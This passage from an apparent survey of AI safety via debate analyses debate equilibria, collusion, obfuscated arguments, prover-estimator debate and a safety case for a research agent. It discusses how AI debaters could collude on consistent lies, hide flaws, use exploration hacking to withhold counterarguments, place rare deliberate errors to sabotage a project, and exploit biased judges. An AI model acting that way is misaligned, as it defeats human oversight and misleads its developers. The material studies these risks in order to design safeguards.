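With the squared-error judge, the debaters' incentive to move closer to the truth weakens as they approach it. The largest error they can share is proportional to the square root of ε, so cutting ε from 0.05 to 0.0005 reduces that error from 4 to 0.4, compared with 0.04 under the other judge. The squared-error judge is probably more realistic, because any smoothly varying preference is nearly flat around its peak.

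A gain this small is also hard to detect. Debaters learn from wins and losses, so they need many debates to distinguish a slight edge from luck. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even one takes about 400 debates, if the difference has to be two standard errors. Detecting the gain from the last step, from 101 to 100, takes about 6,400 debates with the plain judge and about 100,000 with the squared-error judge.

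In both versions, the judge favours the true answer, 100. If a biased judge favours 104 instead, so that 104 replaces 100 in the formula, a shared answer of 104 becomes a strict equilibrium, and a debater who switches to the true answer wins only 45% of the time. More training would then make the debaters' answers cluster more tightly around 104.

Suppose instead that the judge is coarse and tosses a coin whenever both answers are less than 5 from the correct answer. It is then an exact equilibrium for both debaters to answer 104, or for both to answer 98. A debater can switch between these answers without changing its win rate, so neither equilibrium is an attractor.

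### Rules that hold debaters together

The basic game gives debaters no reason to agree, so any tendency to agree must come from something added to it. This could be a habit, such as the conformity that researchers have observed in groups of language models, or an extra rule.

One candidate is a burden of proof. Suppose that Alice answers first, Bob hears her answer, and the judge is sceptical of him if he disagrees. In the numerical example, this can be a penalty of 0.2:

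$$\text{Bob's chance of winning} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\left[\,0.05\,(|a-100| - |b-100|) - 0.2\,\right]\big)}.$$

If Bob repeats Alice's answer, he wins half the time. When Alice says 103, Bob's best challenge is the correct answer, 100, but it wins only 48.8% of the time, so he does better to repeat 103. When she says 106, answering 100 wins 52.5% of the time, so he should challenge her. The two options are equally good when Alice's error is 4, so Bob doesn't challenge first answers from 96 to 104.

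Alice wins half the time with any answer in that range, so she has no reason to prefer 100 to 103. If she starts at 120 and adjusts her answer only while Bob keeps beating her, she may well stop at 104. The game is still zero-sum, and the result doesn't contradict the argument about strict equilibria, because Alice can change her answer within the range without winning less often.

The burden of proof also adds to the error that near-optimal play allows. If Bob passes up gains of less than 0.05, he will leave errors of up to about 8 unchallenged. The penalty accounts for 4 of that 8, and his passing up small gains accounts for the other 4.

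Rewarding the debaters for agreeing has a stronger effect. Suppose each receives 0.6 when they give the same answer and their usual chance of winning when they don't. Two debaters who both say 104 get 0.6 each, while one who switches to the true answer, 100, gets only 0.55. Switching is better only if it wins more than 60% of the time, which happens when the shared answer is off by more than 8.1. Every shared answer within about 8 of the truth is therefore a strict equilibrium.

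This is possible because the game is no longer zero-sum. The debaters split 1.2 if they agree and 1 if they disagree, so, like the drivers, they have a common interest in matching. If Alice says 104, Bob does better by also saying 104 than by giving the right answer, 100.

The band widens as the payment rises. The debaters can keep a shared error of up to 0.8 when each receives 0.51, up to 22 at 0.75, and up to 44 at 0.9. With any payment above one half, they can keep some wrong answers unless the judge punishes even small errors heavily.

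Punishing agreement wouldn't help much either. If each debater gets 0.4 for agreeing, even the shared answer 100 is no longer an equilibrium, because either debater can switch to 101 and win 48.8% of the time. With whole-number answers, one debater ends up at 100 and the other at 99 or 101, which is just enough disagreement to avoid the penalty.

Irving and colleagues warn in their 2018 paper against rewarding both debaters when both are honest. The designers have no independent definition of honesty to base the reward on, so they would have to reward a proxy such as consistency. The debaters could then collude by telling consistent lies. Their method also relies on each debater to point out flaws in the other's arguments, and debaters have less reason to do so when they share a reward.

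Penalizing both debaters causes a similar problem. Suppose that Alice has spotted a flaw that is hard to explain. If she keeps quiet, she has an even chance of winning. If she raises it, the judge has a 12% chance of ending up confused, and otherwise Alice wins 56% of the time. When confusion counts as a draw worth half a win, raising the flaw gives her an expected score of 0.55, so she should do it. When both debaters lose if the judge is confused, raising it gives her 0.49, so she should keep quiet. The penalty therefore leads her to hide a real flaw, even though it appears to encourage clarity. Rewarding concession can similarly give the debaters a shared interest, depending on whether the reward is deducted from the opponent's score.

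### When arguing is costly

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia et al., 2025) models two debaters who care about the truth but dislike revising their opinions. Each debater has a view on each of several yes-or-no propositions. With three propositions there are eight possible positions, one of which is the truth. An argument such as "p, therefore q" rules out every position on which p is true and q is false. A debater whose position is ruled out moves to the nearest one left. The debate may end by chance after any argument.

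Each debater's payoff is

$$u = w \cdot v - d,$$

where $v$ is the number of true beliefs it ends up with, $d$ is the number of times it changed its mind about a proposition, and $w$ is the weight it puts on truth. At $w$ = 2.5, gaining one true belief is worth two and a half changes of mind. The debaters can choose among sixteen ways of picking premises and conclusions, or they can refuse to take part, which ends the debate for both.

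When $w$ is low, the debaters refuse. They keep their starting positions, which are right on half the propositions on average, no better than guessing. Handfield and colleagues call this an agreement to disagree. Mutual refusal is an equilibrium in all four cases they tabulate, with $w$ ranging from 2.5 to 9.5. If Bob is going to refuse, Alice's choice makes no difference, so she may as well refuse too. At $w$ = 9.5 there is also a much better equilibrium, in which both debaters argue from things they believe to conclusions they reject. This exposes conflicts in their own views and leads quickly to the truth.

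When the debaters care more about the truth (when $w$ is higher), their beliefs can become less accurate on average. For some values of $w$, the debaters choose their strategies at random in every equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each must randomise in a way that leaves the other indifferent between its options. So the more Alice wants the truth, the more often Bob has to use strategies that frustrate her, to keep her indifferent.

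In one version, the debaters sometimes accept an invalid argument by mistake, which can permanently rule out the true position. This makes arguing a less reliable way to reach the truth, so they refuse to argue over a much larger range of weights. If this carried over to AI debate, near-optimal debaters might refuse to argue because they don't trust the argument phase, and an observer could wrongly conclude that they had nothing left to dispute.

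In a zero-sum game, however, the debaters can't both prefer silence to argument. If silence helps Alice, it hurts Bob, so he will speak up if he can. Handfield and colleagues measured how far their debaters' interests align and found at least some common interest at every setting they examined. This is a reason for caution about penalizing debaters for arguing or changing their minds without giving the opponent an equal gain, because such penalties can give the debaters a common interest.

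*A Conversational War of Attrition* (2017), by Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, models two jurors who have to agree on a verdict. They take turns proposing one until one juror seconds the other's proposal. Both want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and each has some private evidence. One juror, the hawk, is more troubled by a wrongful acquittal, and the other, the dove, by a wrongful conviction. Both lose some utility with each round of delay.

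In one equilibrium, the hawk picks a verdict based on their own evidence and insists on it forever. The dove can't change the outcome, so they give in at once to save time. The verdict is unanimous but uses none of the dove's information. For every possible later date, there is also an equilibrium in which a juror gives in on that date. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues call these equilibria *deferential*, because in each one a juror concedes because the other won't, rather than because the other has been persuasive.

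Whether such an agreement is stable depends on how the jurors interpret an unexpected move. Suppose the dove is expected to give in but holds out. If the hawk treats this as a mistake, the hawk will keep insisting and the dove will have gained nothing. But the dove loses something by holding out, so the hawk might reasonably infer that the dove has strong evidence. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues prove that if jurors must reason in this second way, and are equally patient and not too biased, this rules out deferential equilibria in which each juror argues for the verdict he leans towards. With enough bias, these equilibria can survive, because the hawk can attribute the dove's stubbornness to the dove's preferences.

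The remaining equilibrium has no fixed end date, and a juror's willingness to go on arguing conveys how strong the evidence is. When the jurors' biases are small compared with their dislike of delay, a juror who concedes has come to agree with the verdict. But a juror may still think the verdict is wrong and give up if the biases are large or the jurors don't mind delay much. Someone who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the juror agreed or gave up.

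In the model, two jurors who are slightly biased in opposite directions also reach the right verdict more often than unbiased jurors, because each argues harder for his side and has to overcome more resistance from the other. A patient juror may even argue against the verdict he currently thinks is right, because agreeing would end the discussion before he could learn how confident the other juror is.

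In the basic game, AI debaters don't need to agree and aren't penalized for delay. But if the rules ended the debate once the debaters agreed, and penalized them for each extra statement, the debater more willing to wait could get the outcome it prefers for reasons unrelated to its evidence.

### When unanimity ends the debate

Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, studies a game where agreement ends the debate. Several AI agents know the right answer to a question and a person doesn't. The agents answer in turn, each hearing the answers before it. If they all give the same answer, the person must accept it without hearing any arguments. Otherwise, each agent presents evidence for its own answer over many rounds, and the person picks the answer that seems most likely at the end.

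Each piece of evidence adds 1 to an answer's score, or slightly more or less than 1 if the answer is true. The person takes the evidence at face value, ignoring that an agent with a stake in the outcome selected it. Each agent mostly wants the person to choose it, and if several agents gave the winning answer, the person picks one of them at random. The agents also have a weak preference for the person to end up right, if they are benevolent, or wrong, if they are malevolent.

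Sornwanee proves two theorems for questions with two possible answers. In both, the agents always end up unanimous, but whether they are unanimously right depends on whether their number is even or odd:

| | Even number of agents | Odd number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Truth easier to support, agents malevolent | All right | All wrong |
| Truth harder to support, agents benevolent | All wrong | All right |

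A game with two agents illustrates the even case. Suppose the truth is easier to support, and both agents want the person to be wrong but care more about winning the prize. If Alice gives the wrong answer, Bob can give the right one and be certain of the prize, whereas agreeing would give him only half a chance of it. Alice foresees this and gives the right answer. Bob would lose if he contradicted her, so he agrees. If the truth is harder to support, the same reasoning leads both to the wrong answer, even if they want the person to be right.

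This is the same condition as at the start of the section. With two debaters, the shared answer is the one that wins a head-to-head debate before this judge. Ending the debate when both agents agree doesn't change this, because each already knows how the debate would go.

Adding a third agent changes the result because two agents on the same side present twice as much evidence as one, so the majority wins regardless of which answer is easier to support. If Alice and Bob disagree, Carol decides the outcome. She has a 50% chance of the prize either way, so even a preference too weak to matter with two agents determines her choice. If she is malevolent, she backs the wrong answer. Bob knows this, so if Alice gives the right answer, he gives the wrong one and shares the prize with Carol. Alice therefore gives the wrong answer at the start, and the others join her.

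The exact dependence on odd and even numbers looks fragile. It comes from assuming that agents calculate perfectly, that evidence of almost equal strength is always available for both sides, and that nobody can rebut anything. A judge who could check a claim would not simply add up the evidence. Still, the theorems give a clear example of how little a user can learn from unanimity. In all four cells of the table, the user receives the same answer from every agent and no arguments.

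### Whether discussion settles

In the models so far, the debaters choose an answer and then defend it. Chung and Duggan study debates in which the answer can change as people argue. There is always a current proposal, and someone can replace it by giving an argument on which another proposal does better.

In what Chung and Duggan call *myopic discussion*, people can use any argument at any time, however often it has been used before. The discussion about the three cars then never ends. The minivan replaces the sports car on fuel economy, the sedan replaces the minivan on fuel economy, the sports car replaces the sedan on cost, and the cycle repeats. Chung and Duggan prove that, with finitely many proposals, this kind of discussion can settle only on a proposal that no argument counts against. Most questions worth discussing have no such proposal.

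*Constructive discussion* adds a memory of how each argument has been used. For example, once someone has used cost to justify a proposal, the group can use cost again only to justify a cheaper one. Each time an argument is reused, it must support a proposal it ranks higher than the last, so the discussion always ends. If every argument ranks all the proposals, the discussion ends at a proposal that some argument ranks first. But the group can reach any such proposal if the arguments come up in the right order.

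Suppose the group starts from the sedan and moves to the minivan on cost, to the sports car on performance, and back to the sedan on fuel economy. The group has now used every argument, so it stays with the sedan. If the group had started from the minivan and used performance, fuel economy and cost in that order, it would have ended with the minivan.

Chung and Duggan then let two people with opposed preferences choose the arguments. The rules of constructive discussion still apply, but each person now plans ahead to get the best final outcome. In their example, a wife likes the sports car most and the minivan least, and her husband has the reverse ranking. She opens by proposing the minivan on cost, which uses up the argument that favours it. He replies by proposing the sports car on performance, to use up the argument for that car. Only fuel economy is left, and it favours the sedan. The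 couple end with the sedan wherever they start.

The general theorem is that such a debate always ends at a single compromise, roughly the median of the proposals that rank highest under each argument, ordered by the debaters' preferences. The compromise is unique because, as before, all equilibria of a zero-sum game give the wife the same payoff. She values no two cars equally, so all equilibria must end with the same car.

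But a unique outcome needn't be correct, because it can depend on the debaters' preferences and the number of arguments. If the wife had liked the minivan most and the sedan least, and her husband the reverse, they would have settled on the sports car, although the cars were the same. Suppose instead that they keep their original preferences but split cost into purchase price, insurance and tax, and that all three rank the cars as cost did. Three of the five arguments then favour the minivan, and it becomes the compromise.

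In the basic game, AI debaters are rewarded for winning, regardless of which answer the user adopts, so they have no reason to compromise unless the judge favours compromises. In that case, both would open with one.

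## Mathematical models of debaters with limited computation

Debaters in the models so far can find the best argument however much computation it takes. When computing power is limited, a debater can tell a lie with little computation that would take far more to expose. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Alice divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which, so Bob has to guess. Alice then splits the range he picks in the same way. After about three hundred splits, the chance that Bob guessed right every time is 1 in $10^{300}$.

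This is an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the example from Beth Barnes, who first described the problem after seeing it in debates between people. The problem doesn't arise in the 2018 theorem, because a debater with unlimited computing power can factor the number. Debate rules can satisfy such a theorem even if an honest debater wins only by searching through every possible solution, which no trained system could do.

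### Debates that a limited debater can win

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) limits the honest debater's computing power but not the dishonest debater's. It considers problems that can be solved in $T$ steps, some of which ask a person for a judgement. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater should do little more work than solving the problem alone would take, and that the judge should need only a fixed number of human judgements, however large $T$ is. In the paper's protocols, the honest debater needs about $T \log T$ steps.

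In the simplest protocol, Alice again writes out every step and the judge checks only the one that Bob disputes. This works if people always give the same answer to the same question. To allow for disagreement, the 2024 paper treats a human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. At each step that needs a human judgement, Alice states the probability that the answer is yes. The debaters then jointly generate a random number that determines the answer, so neither controls it. Bob can stop the debate at any step to challenge Alice's probability, which the judge then checks by polling people.

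The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study, claiming that three quarters of people would agree it has a clear methodological flaw. Bob challenges this claim. Alice wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

The theorem requires that small errors in these probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. A procedure is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the chance of each human answer by at most η changes the chance of the final answer by less than $K\eta$. Averaging a thousand people's answers meets this condition with a small $K$, but checking whether an odd number of them said yes requires a large $K$, because one changed answer reverses the result. The number of judgements grows with $K^2$, so the method saves work only if $K$ is well below the square root of $T$. Even at $K = 1$, the judge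 would need about 20 million judgements with the constants in the proof, because the poll has to be accurate to within 1/600. A more careful proof would presumably need fewer.

If Alice's claim is right, she can win at least 60% of the time whatever Bob does. If it is wrong, Bob can hold her to 40%. These margins also limit how wrong near-optimal debaters can be. Let Alice choose which answer to defend, and suppose she is wrong on a fraction $p$ of questions and wins a fraction $w$ of those debates. Bob could lower $w$ to 0.4, and Alice could raise it to 0.6 by giving the right answers. In an ε-equilibrium neither change can gain more than ε, so

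$$p(w - 0.4) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad p(0.6 - w) \le \varepsilon.$$

Adding these gives $p \le 10\varepsilon$. At ε = 0.01, Alice can be wrong on at most 10% of questions, and this bound doesn't get worse as the problem gets longer. Playing each debate several times and taking the majority verdict would tighten it towards 2ε.

The drawback is that Alice has to write out a complete argument that people could in principle check line by line. For a legal contract, she would have to justify every clause, even though the judge would read only a few sentences. An AI system may also know things for which no such argument of manageable length exists. In recursive debate, the debaters write out only the part in dispute, but this brings back the problem of obfuscation.

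### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument. He only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that an estimate is wrong. She is the *prover* and he is the *estimator*. The game has a depth $d$, the number of times it goes from a claim to one of its subclaims, and a parameter ρ, explained below. In the July 2026 revision of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper, it runs as follows:

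1. Alice says whether the main claim is true. Bob gives a probability $p$ that it is. A random draw turns $p$ into a yes or a no, and Alice earns $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if this matches her answer. The round number $k$ starts at $d$.
2. Alice says whether $p$ is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
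4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false. An agreed rule combines these into a verdict $v$ on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. Alice earns $s(v-p)/\rho^k$, where $s$ is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise.
5. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue. It becomes the current claim, Bob's probability for it becomes $p$, $k$ falls by one, and they return to step 2.
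6. When $k$ reaches 0, the judge decides whether the current claim is true, and Alice earns $s(v-p)$, with the judge's verdict as $v$.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns, so the game is zero-sum. Step 4 checks whether Bob's estimates for the parts agree with his estimate for the whole. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest Alice can recover earlier losses once Bob's estimates are accurate.

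In a small example with one split and ρ = 3, nine studies have tested a drug and six support it. Alice correctly says that most of the studies support it. The opening draw is worth 1/9, the consistency check up to 1/3 and the judge's verdict up to 1. If Bob agrees with her, he loses 1/9.

Suppose he says 0.2 instead. He loses only 0.02 on average from the opening draw, and Alice says his estimate is too low. If he is honest about the individual studies, the draw always gives a majority in favour, and she earns 0.8/3, or about 0.27. To stay consistent with 0.2, he must instead make at least two of the six supporting studies come out false 80% of the time. At least one of the six then gets a probability of about 0.73 or less. Alice picks that study, the judge confirms that it supports the drug, and she again earns at least 0.27. Either way, Bob loses about 0.29 in total, so he should have agreed.

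Now suppose that Alice is obfuscating. She claims that a number has no factor in any of twenty ranges, but one range contains a factor and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives her main claim probability 0 and each subclaim 95%, with exactly one false. These estimates are consistent, so she earns nothing from the first two payments. If she picks a range and says "too low", she is right 95% of the time and earns 0.05, but loses 0.95 the other 5%, so she averages zero. She knows that her argument has a flaw, but this doesn't help her find an error in Bob's estimates.

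Bob could give the same estimates if none of the ranges contained a factor. Alice would then earn 0.05 for a true claim, which is less than the 0.11 Bob would lose by agreeing with her, so he does better to doubt her. The protocol protects Bob from flaws he can't find, but he can use the same protection against a sound argument that depends on every one of its parts being correct.

### Stability and what it costs

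Stability separates the argument about the drug from the one about the twenty ranges. Let $z$ be the true values of the subclaims, $z'$ a random set of values, and $M$ the rule that combines them. The argument is *ρ-stable* at this step if, for every η > 0,

$$\Pr[z'_i \ne z_i] \le \eta \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[M(z') \ne M(z)] \le \rho\,\eta.$$

If each subclaim comes out wrong at most 1% of the time, the conclusion comes out wrong at most ρ% of the time. The argument from nine studies has ρ = 3, because reversing its conclusion takes errors in two of the six supporting studies. ρ is about 4 when two thirds of a large literature supports the conclusion, and 50 when 50 of 99 papers do. An argument that needs all of its $q$ subclaims to be true has ρ = $q$.

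The 2025 preprint defined stability using the conditional probability that each subclaim is true given the ones before it, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the preprint's authors found the error, and the revision uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

The revised theorem has two halves. *Completeness* concerns an honest Alice who knows the answer to every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument. On average, she earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob, however powerful. *Soundness* concerns any Alice, honest or not. For each strategy she might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to

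$$\frac{\text{share of questions she answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where η is as small as desired but makes Bob more expensive as it shrinks. Soundness doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument may lead the protocol to reject a truth, but it doesn't let Alice profit from falsehoods.

The result is an approximate *Stackelberg* equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy before Bob chooses his. The order matters because the proof builds Bob's strategy by playing Alice against herself, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed. Neither player can gain more than α by deviating, taking into account Bob's response to any change by Alice. An ordinary ε-equilibrium meets the same standard with α = ε, because if Alice can't gain more than ε when Bob fails to adjust, she can't gain more when he does.

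If α is below $\beta/\rho^{d+1}$, Alice answers more than a fraction $1 - 5\beta$ of the questions correctly. Near-optimal play is therefore enough in principle, but how close to optimal it must be depends heavily on the depth of the debate. The table shows the largest α that guarantees 95% correct answers (β = 0.01) when the last round is worth up to 1.

| | 1 level | 5 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
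| ρ = 2 | 0.0025 | 0.00016 | 0.000005 |
| ρ = 4 | 0.0006 | 0.000002 | 0.000000002 |
| ρ = 10 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000000000001 |

No one could confirm from a training run that debaters are within two billionths of their best payoff. The other conditions become stricter at the same rate. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, all but about two questions in a billion must have a stable argument with subclaims that Alice can answer.

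Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare their protocol with ordinary recursive debate, where a Bob who can't find flaws picks subclaims at random and catches a single hidden lie about once in $q^d$ debates. Their protocol gives a useful training signal after about $\rho^d$ debates. With ten levels, ten subclaims and ρ = 4, that is about a million debates rather than ten billion, which is a large improvement but still a lot for one signal.

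The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, in the sense that his estimates can be produced by a circuit of limited size that can consult Alice's strategy at every step. The bound on the circuit's size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, about a billion for ten subclaims, and another of $1/\eta^2$, about $10^{17}$ for the ten-level case. The procedure that constructs the circuit needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. The theorem therefore shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training has to find it some other way.

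The theorem offers a check on training. If the debaters have stable arguments and have learned to use them, Alice's average payoff should be at least about $1/\rho^{d+1}$. If they haven't, a good Bob will push it lower. This is an advantage over the basic game, where an even split of wins is not evidence about the truth. But a high payoff is good evidence only if Bob is playing well, because Alice can also get a high payoff for wrong answers if Bob is careless.

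Bob's role is simpler in Li and colleagues' later protocol. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter more. If Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support her but most don't, she must have lied about at least a quarter of the papers she relies on, so Bob catches her at least 25% of the time by picking one of them at random. He doesn't have to know which subclaims are false, and his strategy doesn't depend on Alice's.

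Over $d$ levels, he catches a wrong answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, so a single run has the same weakness when play is only near-optimal. With $\rho = 4$ and ten levels, Alice might lose only one debate in a million by lying. Repeating the debate about three million times would catch her 95% of the time, and lying would then reduce her chance of winning enough for a moderate $\varepsilon$ to rule it out. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use far fewer than $\rho^d$ judgements if asking the judge is the only way to check whether a subclaim is true.

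### Barnes's objection

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post about the first version of the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledge that they haven't settled whether most questions have stable arguments. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also thought the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, was a bit misleading.

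She saw two ways the problem might still go away. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, because they are hard to construct or because an honest debater can usually find a short, stable argument instead. She thought the debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, someone might design a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. A good mathematician, for example, can often see at once that a proposed lemma is false, even if a full proof would be enormous. If the debaters could spot any flaw in this way, a long and fragile argument wouldn't be obfuscated, and a judge should be able to trust it.

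Irving agreed, adding that follow-up experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. He hoped for more debates with human participants and for datasets that probe obfuscation directly.

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case but not of the protocol, questioned whether the update should be so small. He suggested that for most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, it was significant news that they threaten only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem, since anyone can avoid accepting false obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting the honest ones, and she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

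Barnes's objection still applies to the revised definition, though in a milder form. She said the 2025 definition ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The 2026 definition allows such an argument but gives it ρ = $q$, which brings the computation required back to the $q^d$ of exhaustive search. Li and colleagues' lower bound suggests that a cleverer protocol of the same kind won't help. The bound doesn't cover protocols that use what Bob knows about the subclaims, which is roughly what Barnes was asking for. Li and colleagues name such protocols as one way forward.

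It is hard to guess how common stable arguments are. According to the post, they exist whenever a claim has enough independent evidence behind it, which may often be true in empirical science. But someone has to judge whether three pieces of evidence are independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving aren't sure people can.

### Equilibrium in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent works in a sealed datacentre for perhaps twelve hours, does research that would take a human one or two weeks, and sends out something like a research paper.

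The argument needs an approximate global equilibrium because nobody can check the agent's answers directly. If neither debater could gain much from any other policy, the agent behaves as though its goal were to win debates, whatever its actual goals. Its answers then depend on what the game rewards. Buhl and colleagues see this as an advantage because they don't have to define or look for scheming. A local equilibrium isn't enough because of *exploration hacking*. For example, the system might never use certain good counterarguments, so that training doesn't reinforce them and people don't learn of them.

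They divide the claim that training has reached such an equilibrium into three parts:

- **An efficient pair of debaters near equilibrium exists.** This calls for a mathematical proof, such as one showing that Bob needs only a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice.
- **Training has reached a local equilibrium.** Besides diminishing gains from training, the evidence would include outputs that look roughly reasonable.
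- **That local equilibrium is approximately global.** This requires that training can find the global equilibrium in a realistic time and that exploration hacking hasn't kept it away.

The third part is the weakest. Debate is far too large for the algorithms that solve small games, and turning a model's intuitive knowledge into explicit arguments might take enormous trees of subclaims. Buhl and colleagues say it is mostly a hunch that exploration hacking is the main obstacle. One test they propose is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't benefiting from strategies that Bob had failed to explore. The test is less convincing if Bob is a copy of the same model and holds back too.

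Even the second part is harder than it looks when combined with the theorem. A training curve might show that gains have fallen below 0.001 per debate. That would be enough to guarantee 95% correct answers in a one-level debate with ρ = 2, but not in one with ρ = 4.

The rest of the case uses equilibrium to bound the agent's errors. In any approximate global equilibrium, the agent should be wrong at most a small fraction of the time. Training continues while the agent is in use, so that this fraction doesn't rise much as its tasks change. Finally, the agent has to be used in a setting where that many errors can't add up to a disaster.

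### Lies that cost half a percentage point

An error bound of this kind limits an average, so a debater can meet it and still lie on some questions. Suppose Bob always gives the right answer and argues well for it. Alice does the same on 99% of questions, and each wins half of those. On the other 1%, or ten thousand questions in a million, she lies and loses. Her win rate is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Perfect play would give her 0.5, so she gives up only 0.005, and if Bob has nothing to gain by changing, the two are in a 0.005-equilibrium.

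It would take about 40,000 debates to distinguish her win rate from an even one at two standard errors. Her losses are easier to see if they fall on one subject, because sorting the debates by subject would show that she always loses there. Sorting wouldn't help if Bob told the same lies, because each would then win half the debates on every subject. Each could still gain 0.005 by switching to the truth. This is also a 0.005-equilibrium, but the win record would show no sign of the lies.

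Li and colleagues' guarantee that honesty is the best strategy on every question doesn't rule this out. Alice does worse on each question where she lies, but she can still be near-optimal on average if she lies rarely. A stricter standard would require each debater to be within ε of its best on every question. If each lie lowers her score by 0.5 and ε = 0.005, she could not lie at all under this standard. But checking this would require measuring performance on every question, including those that training never reached.

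We also can't tell from the average whether the wrong answers are mistakes or lies. Both lower Alice's payoff equally, and Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. But the difference can matter a lot when the agent is deployed. Suppose an agent takes a thousand actions with a 1% error rate, so about ten are bad, and sabotaging the project would take bad actions at ten particular points. If the errors are independent accidents, the chance that they fall on all ten points is 1 in $10^{20}$. An agent that chooses when to err can act badly at all ten points and keep the same error rate.

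Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst, treating every remaining error as though a fully competent saboteur had chosen it, so their case has to rest on the setting. The datacentre has no outside connection, the developers reset it after each run, and frequent retraining leaves less time for bad actions to accumulate. The final paper also has to pass every one of several debates. If a flawed paper had a 1% chance of passing each debate independently, its chance of passing three would be one in a million. Repeating the debate doesn't help with a flaw that the debaters always miss or have learned not to point out.

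More training should correct a debater's honest mistakes, because a debater that keeps losing will probably stumble on a better answer, which training will then reinforce. It should not help a debater that never tries the better answer, because training can only reinforce answers the debater gives. The safety case therefore depends heavily on evidence that the system has explored its options.

Deliberate flaws are another problem for prover-estimator debate. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two debaters have the same knowledge and similar computing power. If they are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or her context, he thinks she shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from Bob. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails.

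### Judges who are wrong on some questions

All these theorems assume that the human judgements are right, or right on average. The 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate allows people to disagree at random but leaves open what happens if the judge is wrong on some questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two versions of the problem, one where the errors fall on random questions and one where a limited number of errors can fall on any questions.

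Stability helps with the first version much more than with the second. Suppose the judge is wrong about each of the nine drug studies 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.14% of the time, because it usually takes two errors at once to reverse it. Now suppose the six supporting studies form three pairs, and the judge gets both studies in a pair wrong together 1% of the time, perhaps because the same misleading statistic appears in both. The error rate for each study is still 1%, but the majority is now wrong 3% of the time, the most that ρ = 3 allows.

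In a deeper argument, such errors can multiply at every level. If the judge is wrong on a fraction $f$ of the questions at the bottom of an argument with $d$ levels, stability only ensures that the main conclusion is wrong at most a fraction $\rho^d f$ of the time. With $\rho = 4$ and ten levels, this bound exceeds 1, and so guarantees nothing, even if the judge misjudges only one question in a million. Real errors may do less damage than this worst case. But nobody knows the fraction or the pattern of errors in advance, and debaters who learn the pattern have a reason to steer the argument towards questions the judge gets wrong.

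Buhl and colleagues likewise expect random errors to average out over training, but they worry about systematic ones. They would look for systematic errors in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics. This test is open to Wei Dai's objection about questions without known answers. They also don't know how low the systematic error would need to be.

Another commenter on the prover-estimator post, Charlie Steiner, described how a bias might defeat Bob. Suppose people rate positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding claims as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so she can word them to exploit this bias. Bob loses if he gives accurate probabilities, because they disagree with the judge. He could predict the judge's biased verdicts instead, but those estimates may contradict one another, in which case he loses the consistency check.

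Irving didn't dispute this. He replied that a systematic bias can spoil even the full evaluation that debate is meant to speed up, however the debaters behave. Protocols that resist particular kinds of bias might help, but he called the problem a big one. As an example, he said that many organisations plan to use such methods on automated safety research, where the judges have their own bias: "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work."

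## Debates played by people

Debates between people show things that mathematical models leave out, such as how liars dodge questions and judges misread them. In 2019, when language models argued too poorly to take part, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed that people play both debaters and the judge.

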